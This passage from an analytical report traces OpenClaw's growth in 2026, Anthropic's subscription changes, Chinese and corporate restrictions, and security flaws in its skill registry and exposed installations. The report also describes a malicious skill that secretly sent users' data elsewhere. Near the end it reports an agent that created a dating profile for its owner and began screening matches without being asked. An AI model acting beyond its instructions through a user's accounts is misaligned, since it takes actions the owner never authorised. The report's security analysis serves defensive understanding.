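| 5 weeks | No figure | Over 100,000 |
| 14 weeks | 247,000 | Between 100,000 and 150,000 |
| 5 to 7 months | Over 360,000 | 150,000 |

AutoGPT became famous about two weeks after Richards created the repository, while OpenClaw took about two months. On 15 February, Willison (2026) quoted a businessman who said that OpenClaw "went viral two weeks ago". Despite its slower start, OpenClaw had 47,700 forks on 2 March, more than AutoGPT has collected in over three and a half years.

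Stars are no better a measure of use in 2026 than in 2023, and GitHub now has more users to give them. Contributors were again few relative to stars. *ASTELD* (2026), which compiles statistics on OpenClaw from other sources, gives more than 1,800 contributors and 360,000 stars, or about 5 contributors per 1,000 stars. This is close to the lower of the two figures for AutoGPT.

People and their agents proposed 16,859 changes to OpenClaw in March 2026, or one every 2.6 minutes, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). AutoGPT's maintainers had struggled with one every two hours. By mid-July, OpenClaw had accumulated 68,858 commits in under eight months, while the 15 frameworks that Zhang and colleagues had studied had 86,241 in total over their whole histories. These counts are no longer a good measure of human effort. Steinberger's team spent the summer using OpenClaw to build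 OpenClaw, and according to the project's announcement, thousands of people made their first ever code contribution to it.

### How many people run it

Estimates of use are large but don't agree. An estimated 135,000 installations were running when Anthropic restricted the program in April, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news report. *ASTELD* gives more than 500,000 installations and three million monthly users for the same month. It also reports that checks in late March found about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. The two half-million figures may well be the same count. If they aren't, nearly every owner had exposed their agent to the internet.

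OpenClaw's foundation claims "4.5 million new claws being born every week" without defining a claw. If each were a new user, one week would add more people than *ASTELD* counted in a month, so the figure probably includes repeated or automated installations.

A count of running installations is much better evidence than a count of stars, even though a scan can count a machine twice or miss one behind a home router. It seems safe to say that at least 100,000 copies were running in spring 2026. Skills were also heavily used, with 62 million downloads by 22 June. Half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer, and the most downloaded tenth accounted for 47% of the total.

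There was little sign that spring of anyone making much money from OpenClaw. *ASTELD* counts 180 start-ups built around it, with combined revenue of $320,000 a month, or about $1,800 each, and no Fortune 500 customers. But companies can use free software without being anyone's customer, so the lack of Fortune 500 customers is weak evidence that large companies weren't using it. Microsoft has since used OpenClaw's code in Scout, its own always-on agent for businesses.

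### Anthropic, the name and the subscriptions

Steinberger had named Clawdbot after an earlier assistant of his, Clawd, whose name was a play on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic complained about its trademark just as the project was becoming famous, and on 27 January he changed the name to Moltbot. Three days later he changed it again, to OpenClaw, because he didn't like the new name. The complaint had no other effect, and the old web addresses still led to the same code.

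Anthropic's decisions about subscriptions had more effect. Many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, for a flat monthly fee of $20 or more, instead of paying for each token through the API. An agent that worked day and night could use far more computing power than the fee covered.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Changed its servers so that outside tools, including OpenClaw, stopped working with subscriptions |
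| Mid-February | Rewrote its terms to limit subscription log-ins to its own products |
| 4 April | Required OpenClaw users to pay for their usage separately |
| May | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents |
| 15 June | Suspended that plan and let outside apps draw on subscriptions |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to some of its more expensive plans |

The reason was capacity. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Users could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid for what they used, but The Next Web (2026) reported that this would cost some of them up to 50 times as much. Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers and shared workarounds. Some users looked into models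 they could run at home.

The credit that Anthropic announced in May was worth $20 to $200 a month, depending on the subscription. VentureBeat reported that usage would be charged against it at API prices and that unused credit would expire. Customers complained, and some said they were moving to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) noted that OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex. On the day the credit was due to start, Anthropic withdrew it within about two hours.

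Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* now states that its command-line tool still draws on the subscription when a user signs in with one. OpenClaw's documentation from June describes running Claude through that tool, so subscribers are probably in about the same position as before April, within the limits of their plans. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* describes the October credits, which add $100 or $200 a month for individuals on the two Max plans and nothing for those on the cheaper Pro plan.

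Anthropic made running a Claude agent much more expensive almost overnight, though this lasted about ten weeks at most. No other gatekeeper could have acted so quickly, and Anthropic could have done the same for safety reasons. But a higher price affects harmless and dangerous agents alike, and someone with a serious purpose could pay it. Users could also switch to other good models, which AutoGPT's users could not do in 2023.

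### Governments and employers

Of the governments in these accounts, China's restricted OpenClaw the most. Its industry ministry had issued a warning about the program by mid-February, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*. In March the authorities restricted its use by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk that it would leak or delete data. The restrictions covered office computers but not private users. Meanwhile, several local governments announced support for businesses based on OpenClaw, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced their own services. The restrictions may have protected state offices, but they didn't stop OpenClaw from spreading in China. In *ASTELD*'s figures for that spring, China ranked third among sources of visits to OpenClaw's website, with traffic up about fifteenfold in a month.

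Employers also changed course quickly. A February headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) reported that Meta and other AI companies had restricted OpenClaw over security fears. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approached Steinberger about a job. In March Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had helped make OpenClaw famous, as *Governance by Design* (2026) notes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May his company was testing a product based on it. Both companies seem to have objected to employees installing the program themselves, which would not rule out selling a version that the company controlled.

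### The skill registry

ClawHub had no equivalent in 2023, when AutoGPT's users found plugins and modified copies of the program scattered around GitHub. ClawHub's owners can remove a skill to stop new users from installing it. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one.

Security researchers at Cisco tested one skill from an outside developer and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. According to *Governance by Design*, a clean-up in early 2026 left about 3,500 of the more than 10,700 published skills. However, Xiong and Zhang reconstruct a total of 33,399 for 20 March. The different dates may explain part of the conflict, because people created at least 26,000 skills that month. New skills soon outnumbered those the clean-up removed, and the registry listed 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 three weeks later.

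Hardly anyone reviews the skills in public. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained text suggesting that they used a sensitive ability. For 58%, that ability was running shell commands. The detector matches text patterns, so it also flags harmless skills, and many useful tasks need the shell.

The registry runs three automatic scanners, which cover nearly every skill but often disagree. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. To see which scanner was right, two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without knowing the scanners' results. They judged whether each skill gave a definite reason for human review, which is a lower bar than whether it was malicious.

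| Scanner | Share of the problem skills it caught | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis, which checks files without running them | 22% | 75% |

About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review. The sample came from only 276 skills whose March files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ for the whole registry.

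A flag rarely led to removal that summer. Only 1,601 of the skills listed on 22 June had disappeared by 14 July, so even if all of those had been flagged, more than 93% of the flagged skills remained. Most flags marked a skill as "suspicious", and deleting 24,000 skills on such weak evidence would have harmed many honest authors. But ClawHub also became harder for outsiders to check between March and June, when the public archive of skill files went offline and the text of users' comments disappeared.

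### Exposed agents and safer settings

Attackers could have used known flaws to take over more than 15,000 of the roughly 500,000 installations that the March checks found online, according to *ASTELD*. That is about 3%, but an agent like this may have access to its owner's email, files and accounts. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

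Such findings led to changes in the software. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, added stronger sandboxing, approval controls, user permissions and a record of what agents do. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, judged that the program could increasingly meet companies' security concerns, "but not necessarily by default". The Register, a technology news site, noted that users still had to switch on the sandbox and that the program stored passwords unencrypted. Three years earlier, AutoGPT's README had likewise recommended a virtual machine without requiring one.

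### Steinberger joins OpenAI

On 14 February 2026, less than three months after publishing Warelay, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had spent the previous week talking to the major laboratories in San Francisco. He wrote that keeping OpenClaw open source had always been important to him and that he was setting up a foundation for it. Sam Altman confirmed the job and the foundation the next day and promised that OpenAI would continue to support the project, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026).

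The foundation now exists as an American non-profit, and its announcement names ten paid staff. Until then, the project had depended on volunteers, who were struggling to turn an experiment into something companies could rely on, according to Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on security and on ClawHub. The University of Michigan is the largest donor.

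The foundation aims to be "the Switzerland of AI", open to every laboratory's models. But it is not fully independent of OpenAI, which is a major donor, and Steinberger, who leads a team there, still makes the technical decisions. If he steered the project towards OpenAI's models, others could continue from a copy under the MIT licence, but without the name, the staff or the registry.

Public interest has fallen far since its peak in March, and monthly commits dropped from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. But the project is still active. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), released in the autumn, brought better backups and a way to discover installed skills. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) reports that on the project's first anniversary, The New Stack interviewed Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, about winning over large companies.

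### 2023 again, with better models

As with earlier agents, one programmer released OpenClaw without asking anyone's permission, and it spread before institutions had formed a view of it. A model company again limited access to save computing power, and users again decided how closely to supervise their agents.

The biggest difference is that agents can now do things people care about. ChaosGPT got no further than posting two tweets. One OpenClaw agent reportedly negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. Another created a dating profile for Jack Luo, a computer science student, and began screening possible matches, though he had only told it to explore what it could do. Neither owner was malicious, and Luo reported no lasting harm, but an agent that misreads a vague instruction can now act on the misunderstanding through its owner's accounts.

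Control has also shifted from model providers towards the people who distribute the software. OpenAI could have stopped nearly every capable AutoGPT agent in April 2023 by refusing to serve them, whereas Anthropic could only raise OpenClaw users' price for one good model among several. But those users get their updates from one foundation and many of their skills from one registry. Setting a safer default or removing a skill can therefore affect far more people than Richards could reach once thousands had copied his code, although anyone who objects can still keep an old version.
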